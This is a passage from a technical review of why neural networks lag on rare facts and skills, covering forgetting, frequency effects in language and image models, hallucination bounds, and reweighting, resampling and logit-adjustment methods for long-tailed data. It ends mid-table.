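of full strength. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.0001, a pattern in 1% of examples settles at 91%, one in 0.1% at 50% and one in 0.01% at 9%. More training doesn't raise these levels.

In this model, a rare fact settles at a strength above zero, but that strength may be too low for the network to state the fact. A test that counts only correct answers would then show a threshold even though the underlying strength changes smoothly. This could reconcile the steady accumulation in the OLMo 2 experiment with facts that a network apparently never learns.

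The same model links forgetting to the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Early in training, the number of patterns the network retains grows with the number of steps T as T^(1/s), the same exponent that the quantization model gives for the number of skills as data grows. Forgetting eventually stops this growth. However, Gao and colleagues assume a single forgetting rate for every pattern, whereas Huang and colleagues derive forgetting from competition with common tasks.

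Poor answers can also exaggerate how much a model has lost. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements of each. For some earlier facts, the model then answered none of the test questions correctly. Yet statements of those facts kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability that the original training had produced. In about the same share of the failed answers, the model gave the newest fact instead. Later training had mostly masked the earlier facts rather than removed them.

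### When recurring tasks survive

Some research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks in sequence, appears to contradict the idea that skewed data makes a network forget. In *Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference*, Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognize images, with new classes in each phase of training. Images of old classes kept appearing, but the number from each class fell as a power of the number of phases since that class was introduced. The researchers compared this with a constant number of old images per phase and with an exponential decline, keeping the total number of old images equal. The table gives final accuracy across all classes on two standard image datasets.

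| Old images in later phases | CIFAR-100, 10 phases | CIFAR-100, 20 phases | Tiny ImageNet, 10 phases | Tiny ImageNet, 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| exponential decline | 37.3% | 35.9% | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| constant number | 39.9% | 38.6% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| power-law decline | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 27.0% |

Training on all classes at once gave 50.5% on CIFAR-100 and 34.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The power-law schedule thus prevented much of the forgetting, and its advantage grew with the number of phases.

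This power law applies to tasks that start out common and become rare, whereas some tasks in the mixtures of Huang and colleagues are rare from the beginning. In the power-law experiment, each image class was fully represented in the first phase, so the network could learn it before it became scarce. The results show that occasional examples can preserve a skill the network has already learned, which is easier than building a new one from occasional examples.

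The reminders also helped less when they were scarcer. When Gandhi and colleagues reduced the minimum share of images for old classes from 10% to 1%, accuracy under the power law fell from 43% to 29% on CIFAR-100 and from 25% to 16% on Tiny ImageNet. At the 1% minimum, a constant number of old images did slightly better than the power law on Tiny ImageNet. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), which studies long sequences of tasks with recurring data, likewise identifies how often data recurs as a main influence on whether a network learns more than it forgets.

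*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that when a linear model learns regression tasks in random order, forgetting can diminish even if no task is repeated. The proof assumes that a single set of parameters solves every task perfectly, so updates for one task need not permanently damage performance on another. Huang and colleagues expect the same of a network wide enough for all its tasks.

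Longer gaps can even help when a model sees the same examples many times. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a 100-million-parameter model lost most of its advantage on previously seen text after training on 1 to 5 billion further tokens. They then trained a model of this size repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 passes when each pass had 0.85 billion tokens in total, and after about 175 when each had 1.6 billion. They argue that the longer gap gave the model time to forget the details of individual examples, which delayed overfitting.

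The longer passes also contained more web text, and even a small amount of it greatly improved the results, so spacing doesn't account for the whole difference. The mathematics data made up at least a quarter of the mixture in every run, so it was much more common than the rare tasks in the OLMo experiments. The two results are compatible if a model can forget particular examples while keeping the skill they have in common. For a very rare task, a model may forget the examples before it has seen enough of them to learn the skill.

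Size also affects forgetting when a trained model moves on to new material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss, but continuing to train on the old kind of data reduced forgetting much more than size did. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that making a rare task more common may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

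## Whether released language models still lag on rare facts and tasks

All four explanations predict that larger models should learn more rare facts and tasks. Longer training alone should also be enough if small gradients are the only obstacle, but not if the model has no spare capacity or forgets each rare example before the next one arrives. Comparisons of released models seldom isolate the effect of longer training, because developers tend to change size, data and training length together. They can still show whether the gap between common and rare material is closing. Researchers usually count or estimate how often a fact or task appears in the training data and compare that with the model's accuracy on it.

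### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. They used software that recognizes people, places and things to find documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

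The document counts are rough. When the researchers checked documents for 300 questions by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The questions about rare facts weren't harder to understand, since human annotators who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. However, reading an answer in a passage is a different task from recalling it.

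To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters each, one on C4, a collection of web text, and the other on a copy of C4 without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency range. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small, because the first model could rarely answer them either. This is good evidence that the documents cause much of the accuracy on common facts. But the deletions removed about 30% of C4, including a lot of other text about the same subjects, and reduced every sampled question's document count to zero instead of making common facts rare.

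Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size, increasing by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need from 10¹⁵ to more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach competitive accuracy. The estimate accounts only for model size, so it leaves out any gains from better data, longer training or reasoning before answering.

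Gu and colleagues tested released models for the threshold that their capacity theory predicts. They used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about Wikidata facts, and estimated each fact's frequency from the monthly views of the related Wikipedia page. They defined a model's threshold popularity as the lowest popularity above which it answers 60% of the questions correctly. In three families of open models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, the threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, so larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts. The rate of decline differed between families, which Gu and colleagues attribute to architecture and training data.

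This supports the prediction that size helps with rare facts, but is weaker evidence that capacity is the reason. The quantization model also predicts a power law. Page views measure what people read, which may differ from how often the training data states a fact. The 60% is an average over all facts above the threshold, so a gradual decline in accuracy would also produce a threshold.

### Rare versions of a common skill

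Frequency also predicts accuracy on tasks that a model could do by following a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number appeared in its training data. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. It got 88% of addition problems right, and the gap was 17 points.

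"Rare" is relative here, since all the first numbers were below 100 and even the rare ones appeared millions of times. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that such confounders may remain.

Smaller models had smaller gaps because they failed on nearly everything except the most common numbers. Given eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and did equally well on common and rare numbers. The gap between common and rare material can therefore widen as models improve and close only later, so a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at rare material than its predecessors.

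McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, dealt with the problem of difficulty by comparing common and rare versions of the same task. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but three of them are much more common in web text than the rest. A shift of 13 is a convention on message boards, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. The version of GPT-4 available in mid-2023 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. It showed similar differences on other tasks:

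| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
| Apply a linear function | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Translate into a word game | Pig Latin (adds "-ay") | 39% | invented variant (adds "-uv") | 13% |

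Difficulty can't easily explain these results. A shift of 2 takes fewer steps than a shift of 3, which GPT-4 decoded correctly 76% of the time. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain them either, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 was better at shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't released, may contain the shifts in different proportions from C4.

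GPT-4 answered these questions without working through them first. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. On five pairs of tasks, it did about equally well on the common and rare versions. Many of its scores were near 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder, and differences reappeared. o1-preview was better at sorting a list into alphabetical order than into reverse order when the words all began with the same letter. It was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than one of 12 when the hidden message was an unlikely sequence of words.

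Rare versions of a task could also take more reasoning tokens, even when accuracy was nearly the same. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer second-letter version.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) introduces a method that writes a general strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. This method also helps most with uncommon ciphers, and the paper suggests that this may be because the added text explains what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models already had the skills they needed, such as counting through the alphabet, but didn't combine them reliably. The invented tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into training data test something different, because a model can't use common skills to work out which of 100 arbitrary tokens stands for which number.

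### Rare concepts in images

The same relationship appears in models that connect images and text. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both an image and its caption across five training collections. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. For CLIP models, which match images to descriptions, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency.

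Common concepts may have more training images that closely resemble the test images, but this does not fully explain why models are more accurate on them. When models were trained on a collection of 200 million samples without the 50 million most similar to the test images, accuracy fell substantially but still rose with concept frequency. The relationship also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

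These checks don't make the concepts equally difficult. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of that gap could arise because rare concepts like the tropical kingbird are hard to tell apart from similar ones. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

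### Why the tail matters for accuracy

Rare cases together can make up a large share of the data, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated how much ignoring them increases error. He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. In a training set of n examples, many subtypes appear only once. Some of these are so rare that they will probably never come up again, but others have a frequency of around 1/n and are reasonably likely to appear in a test. One example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to memorize both to get close to the lowest possible error.

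In Feldman's numerical example, the 50,000 training examples come from a population of 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. Each of these subtypes has an expected frequency of about 0.47/50,000, so together they account for about 8% of new cases. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right 10% of the time, so a learner that fails to memorize these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible learner's rate of about 15%.

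Memorized examples may also help models handle new combinations of features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). Feldman's argument covers only predictions about the same subtype as the memorized example, so it may understate the value of rare examples.

Even the best learner makes errors on subtypes that never appeared in training. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the share of new cases that belong to unseen subtypes is about equal to the share of training examples whose subtype appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example, that share is 17%, and a learner that guesses on the unseen subtypes gets about 15% of all cases wrong.

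*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies this estimate to facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as birthdays. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match real frequencies, so it gives unseen birthdays about the right total probability. But the training data doesn't show which of these dates belongs to which person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining.

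A larger model or more passes over the same data would not remove this source of error, because the missing facts aren't in the data. The result doesn't apply to skills such as arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. It also doesn't predict that a model will invent false answers about facts that appear repeatedly in training. The result depends on calibration, so a less well calibrated model could invent fewer facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines this tension.

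A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when uncertain.

### Storage and recall in newer models

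*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that newer models increasingly give the same standard answers to common factual questions, which makes rare facts a better way to tell them apart. The most detailed recent measurements are in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it.

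To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two about the fact in its original direction and two in reverse. For example, they might ask where a band played its first show, and also which band played its first show at that venue. They counted the fact as recalled if the model got all four right in most attempts.

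The table compares how Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, did on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the pages. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

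By this measure, the model had stored nearly all the less popular facts but often couldn't recall them. The standard for recall is stricter, since a fact must pass all four recall tests but only one of the two storage tests. This lowers recall scores for both popular and less popular facts. It can also make the gap between the two groups larger for recall than for storage, because storage scores near 100% leave little room for a difference. All the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

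For these facts, at least, limited capacity is no longer the main obstacle in the strongest models, though it may still be in smaller ones. Gemma 3, a family of open models, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Even the least-viewed pages are about subjects that have a Wikipedia article, so a model that has stored 94.5% of those facts could still lack most of what its training data contains about a village doctor who has no article.

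The gap in long answers also depends on the model. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested models on subjects of high, medium and low popularity. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models had a roughly twofold gap between popular and rare subjects.

The gaps are much smaller when only the subject changes and the reasoning stays the same. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests models on causal explanations about well-known and obscure subjects, using the same commonsense principles for both. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, scored 68.5% on the well-known subjects and 67.9% on the obscure ones. Every model tested did worse on obscure subjects, and even correct answers contained more invented details about them. For o3, however, the difficulty of the reasoning mattered far more than the rarity of the subject.

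### Reasoning and search at answer time

Reasoning helps with rare facts, even though a simple fact doesn't need to be worked out in steps. For Gemini-3-Pro, the improvement was nearly twice as large on less popular facts as on popular ones. Across the models designed to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has already learned. But inference could account for part of the difference, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

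Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two ways this could work. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and stating related facts can make the right one easier to retrieve. But a model that invents a related fact along the way is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

Models may not yet use reasoning as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that an instruction to think step by step improves recall on trivia questions, even in models that already reason by default. Such models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming, where their training has rewarded good reasoning. The paper shows that similar training can improve recall too.

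Search removes much of the need to remember rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts, the reverse of the usual pattern. Adding three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search to each question improved accuracy at every frequency, especially for rare facts. However, the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when a fact was rare.

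Search and reasoning can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tests models on matching names in a text to the right entries in a database. A reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and a search component was 83.7% accurate overall, about the same as a standard model with 8 billion parameters (83.5%). On rare entries, the smaller model was 6 to 7 points more accurate.

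Search works less well for rare procedures, since a model that finds a description of an unusual cipher may still apply it incorrectly. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code for these procedures, which works the same way whether a cipher shifts letters by 12 places or 13.

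## Reweighting and resampling rare examples

If a test weights every skill equally, the training loss should too. Ordinary training weights skills by frequency, so a network can fail to learn hundreds of rare ones with little effect on its average loss, as in the earlier example with 1,000 skills.

Rebalancing can also affect all four proposed causes of the lag. Giving a rare skill's examples more weight makes learning the skill lower the loss more, enlarges its gradient, and raises its priority when capacity is limited. Sampling those examples more often has the same three effects and also shortens the gaps between them, which gives the network less time to forget them.

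### Formulas for weights and sampling

The simplest weights are inverse frequencies. With K skills, the loss on skill k gets the weight

wₖ = 1 / (K pₖ)

so that every skill contributes 1/K of the total. This is a case of importance weighting, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to estimate results for one population from a sample of another.

Resampling can stop partway between the original frequencies and equal ones. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, draw an example of class j with probability

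nⱼ^q / (n₁^q + n₂^q + … + n_K^q)

where nⱼ is the number of examples in the class and q lies between 0 and 1. Setting q to 1 keeps the original frequencies, and setting it to 0 makes all classes equally common. Some researchers write the same formula with a temperature τ, which is 1/q. One of the datasets Kang and colleagues use, ImageNet-LT, has 1,280 images in its largest class and five in its smallest. The network sees the largest class 256 times as often as the smallest when q = 1, and 16 times as often when q = 1/2.

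Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive intermediate weights from the idea that a class's thousandth image adds less than its tenth, because it often nearly duplicates an earlier one. Suppose a class has N distinct examples to find. If the images so far cover E of them, the next image is new with probability 1 − E/N. Adding up these probabilities over n images gives the effective number of samples,

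Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

Each image then gets a weight proportional to 1/Eₙ. When N = 1, all the weights are equal, and as N grows they approach inverse class frequencies. The table shows how much more an image from the smallest class of ImageNet-LT would count than one from the largest.

| Weights | Smallest class relative to largest |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| inverse square root of frequency | 16 |
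| effective number, N = 100 | 20 |
| effective number, N = 1,000 | 145 |
| inverse frequency | 256 |

Nobody knows the true N, so Cui and colleagues use one value for a whole dataset and tune it. They report large gains on several image datasets and note that plain inverse-frequency weights often do poorly on real data. The gains may depend on the baseline. On iNaturalist 2018, which has photographs of 8,142 species, Kang and colleagues got 61.7% accuracy from an ordinary network, while an earlier paper had reported 61.1% for a version of the effective-number method.

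### One heavy example or a hundred draws

Weighting and resampling give the same gradient on average, but weighting makes it noisier. Suppose a rare skill makes up 0.1% of the data and should count 100 times as much. If we weight the examples and train in batches of 256, about 77% of batches contain no example of the skill, and in the rest each such example has 100 times the ordinary weight. If we resample instead, an average batch contains about 26 examples of the skill, each with its ordinary weight.

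The difference is easy to calculate if every example of the skill has a gradient of size g. Either method contributes 0.1g per draw on average. The variance per draw is

weighting: 0.001 × (100g)² − (0.1g)² = 9.99g²

resampling: 0.1 × g² − (0.1g)² = 0.09g²

Weighting therefore has about 111 times the variance. *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (Patil, Belt and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that resampling gives gradients with lower variance. The difference disappears when every update uses the whole dataset. It also doesn't measure how much the network can learn from the examples. If the skill has only five, a hundred draws repeat each of them 20 times.

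### Why the effect of weights can fade

A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, rare or common, so example weights no longer determine which examples it fits at the expense of others.

Training still continues, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. For a correctly classified example, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m measures how far the right answer's score is above that of its competitor. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives

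w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. That matters a great deal when margins are around 5. But gradient descent can always lower the loss further by making the parameters larger, which also makes all the margins larger. Once the margins reach 500, a reduction of 4.6 is less than 1% of the margin.

A classifier on a line shows where this leads. Suppose the common example nearest the boundary is at 0 and the nearest rare one is at 2. If a is the steepness with which the classifier's score changes, the boundary with the lowest loss is at

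b = 1 − ln w / (2a)

With w = 100, the boundary is at 0.54 when a = 5, which leaves more room for the rare class. It moves to 0.95 when a = 50 and to 0.995 when a = 500. As a grows, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is halfway between the two examples and as far as possible from both. This solution depends only on where the nearest examples are. A hundred copies of the rare example have the same effect as a weight of 100, so their effect also fades as a grows. Deleting common examples can have a lasting effect, because it may remove the one nearest the boundary.

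Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent approaches this solution in linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave similarly. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the predictions.

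Networks trained with different example weights agreed on about 82% of test labels, while networks that differed only in their random starting parameters agreed on 78%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some randomness. Still, the example weights apparently mattered no more than the random starting parameters.

Byrd and Lipton also removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate. The network still assigned too many test images to the larger class. Since removing images clearly changed its predictions and weighting didn't, they suggest discarding common examples instead of weighting rare ones when the dataset is large enough.

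Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to weighted losses in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear model can separate its training data, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin solution for any bounded weights. For certain nonlinear networks, they proved that the margin approaches the same maximum when the penalty on large parameters is very weak.

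A linear model approaches the solution slowly. The bound on its distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. Reweighting the examples changes the constant in this bound. Larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary speed up learning, but rare examples aren't necessarily the nearest ones.

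### When weights still matter

Most training stops long before the effect of example weights disappears. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over a dataset. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of the models trained with the heaviest weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also preserves some of the effect of weighting. In the example on a line, it keeps the steepness from growing without limit, so the boundary stays shifted. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't stop the parameters from growing or preserve the effect. A smaller project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same difference between L2 regularization and dropout. Weights are awkward to use because the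 effect of a weight of 100 on the final network depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

Weights also have a permanent effect when a model can't fit all its training data. Xu and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the weights then help determine the solution. A network with too little capacity can't fit all its data either. In the example from the theory of Huang and colleagues, a network of width 4 kept a common feature with a utility of 0.059 and left out a rare one with a utility of 0.050. Doubling the weight on the rare task raises the rare feature's utility to 0.1, so the network keeps it instead of the common one.

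Language-model pretraining is closer to this case than to the cat and dog experiment, because ordinary text often allows several plausible next words and a model usually sees most of its training text only a few times. Fading is a bigger concern when developers fine-tune a large network for many passes over a small dataset.

The lasting effect of weights can be harmful. In *FOSSIL*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 3,000 artificial examples, with 19 common examples for every rare one. The network recognized 44% of rare test cases without weights and 31% with fixed class weights. This is one small test with large variation between runs, but if the effect of the weights had only faded, they would have made no difference instead of making the results worse.

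### Changing the margins

If gradient descent determines the margins of all examples, one response is to change the loss so that it requires different margins. The LDAM loss, from 2019, subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so the network has to raise that score further. The amount is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples in the class, so it is four times as large for a class with five images as for one with 1,280.

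Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, derive a correction from probability theory. A network's score for a class, called a logit, reflects both how well the input fits the class and how common the class is. Since the balanced test makes all classes equally common, one can subtract the second part:

adjusted logit = logit − τ ln(class frequency)

τ is the strength of the adjustment, and τ = 1 removes the effect of frequency completely. Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the training data, a common class makes up the other 99%, and the network gives the rare class a probability of 10% for some image. That is ten times the rare class's share of the data, while the common class's probability of 90% is slightly below its share. After adjustment with τ = 1, the rare class has a probability of about 92%.

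Developers can apply this correction after training or build it into the loss, but both approaches involve a trade-off. In *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023), a stronger adjustment improved accuracy on the rarest classes but reduced it on all the others. The best compromise was τ = 1/4.

The effect of adding a fixed amount to the logits inside the loss can fade just as the effect of a weight does, because a weight is equivalent to a fixed change in margin. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) therefore combines fixed additions to the logits with multiplication of the logits. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) describes the additions as useful early in training and the multiplication as useful late. In the example on a line, halving the margin of every rare example within the loss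 moves the final boundary to 2/3. The nearest rare example is then twice as far from the boundary as the nearest common one, however large the parameters become.

The correction after training has a different weakness because it requires a calibrated network, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) emphasizes. If an overconfident network gives the rare class in the example above a probability of 0.01% instead of 10%, the adjustment raises it only to about 1%.

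It also assumes that rare classes look the same in the training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption fails when developers fine-tune all of a large model's parameters. The model learns to represent the few training images of a rare class as a tight cluster, but its representations of new images from that class remain spread out.

In their conference slides, Menon and colleagues distinguish two problems with imbalanced classes. A model may predict common classes too often, and it may generalize poorly from the few examples of a rare class. Logit adjustment directly addresses only the first problem. It also works only when some answers are more common than others, so it couldn't help with the rare parity subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' work, where the answers are balanced.

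### Rebalancing only the last layer

Kang and colleagues separated the two problems by training an image classifier in two stages. They first trained the whole network on ImageNet-LT at the original class frequencies. They then froze the earlier layers, which compute features, and retrained only the last layer, which turns those features into a score for each class. In this second stage, they drew all classes equally often. The test set had the same number of images for each class.

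| Training | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original frequencies | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| square-root sampling (q = 1/2) | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| equal sampling (q = 0) | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| original, then equal sampling for the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| original, then equal sampling for the last layer only | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

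Retraining only the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the rarest classes. The network had therefore already learned features that could distinguish many rare classes, but its last layer was biased toward common ones. Features learned at the original frequencies also gave better overall results than features learned with rebalanced sampling.

The last layer has a vector of parameters for each class, and the vectors for common classes had grown longer, which raises those classes' scores. Shrinking the longer vectors, without retraining, gave 49.4% accuracy. On Places-LT, a dataset of scenes, the same correction raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 8.2% to 31.8% and lowered it on the most common from 45.7% to 37.8%.

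After retraining, the rarest classes in ImageNet-LT were still 34 points behind the most common. Rebalancing the last layer can't supply features that the network never learned, but it still helps when combined with the margin methods. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that this rebalancing further improves accuracy on rare classes even after training with a loss that accounts for class frequency.

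### Faster learning without better generalization

Rebalancing can help a network learn a rare skill sooner without helping it handle new cases. In a version of the parity task, Patil and colleagues found that the loss fell faster when they sampled rare subtasks more often throughout training. Each input included 50 random bits, so a program could keep generating new examples of even the rarest subtask. Robots learn from a limited number of human demonstrations, and the researchers warn that constant oversampling usually leads to overfitting in that setting.

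Two robot studies appear to disagree about resampling. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, find it largely ineffective, while Patil and colleagues report that temperature sampling helps. Both groups fine-tuned pretrained models on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
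| Demonstrations per task | 5 to 46 | 15 to 50 |
| Success at original frequencies | 26.5% | 76% |
| Success with fixed resampling | 25.1% (q = 0.75), 25.1% (q = 0.5), 27.1% (q = 0.25) | 77% (q = 0.2) |
| Success with changing frequencies | not tested | 85% (q from 1 to 0.2) |

Fixed resampling made almost no difference to average success in either study. The differences in the first study are small enough to be chance, since each figure is based on about 900 trials. In the second, fixed resampling even reduced success from 74% to 63% on one of the groups of tasks it made more common. The improvement in that study came from sampling tasks at their original frequencies at first and gradually moving toward equal ones, which Zhu and colleagues didn't try.

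The two studies also differ in other ways that could matter. They started from different pretrained models, and tasks in the first had as few as five demonstrations, so resampling drew on less varied examples. Patil and colleagues also trained models from scratch on a second benchmark, with 3,000 demonstrations of some tasks and 50 of others. Their smallest model failed to generalize to any task at the original frequencies but did better with temperature sampling, which fits the idea that rebalancing matters most when capacity is limited. However, results on this benchmark depended on the exact sampling schedule, and the best schedule for rare tasks wasn't the best for common ones.

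To find out why repetition didn't help, Zhu and colleagues compared the model with one trained on a nearly balanced set of demonstrations. On the rare tasks, the model trained on uneven data was about four times as likely to fail while reaching for the object, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. This model hadn't learned where to move when an object was in a new position, and extra copies of the same five demonstrations contain no new positions.

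They then created new examples by taking reaching movements from common tasks and replacing the object with one from a rare task. Adding six such examples per task raised the average success rate from 26.5% to 36.1%, and common tasks improved too. On a physical robot with six tasks, the method raised the success rate from 39.1% to 54.1%. The comparison suggests the rare tasks needed more varied data rather than more weight.

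### Rare classes in reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from correct answers, reinforcement learning can improve it further by rewarding good answers that it produces itself. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training favors the answers that scored above the average for that question. Most of the questions still come from common classes.

Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that identifies species in photographs. They also tried a weighted version that strengthens updates for classes that are both rare and poorly recognized. A class's weight depends on its rarity multiplied by the model's error rate on it at the start of reinforcement learning, and no class gets less than its normal weight. The table shows accuracy on squirrel species.

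| Training | Species with under 20 images | All species |
|---|---|---|
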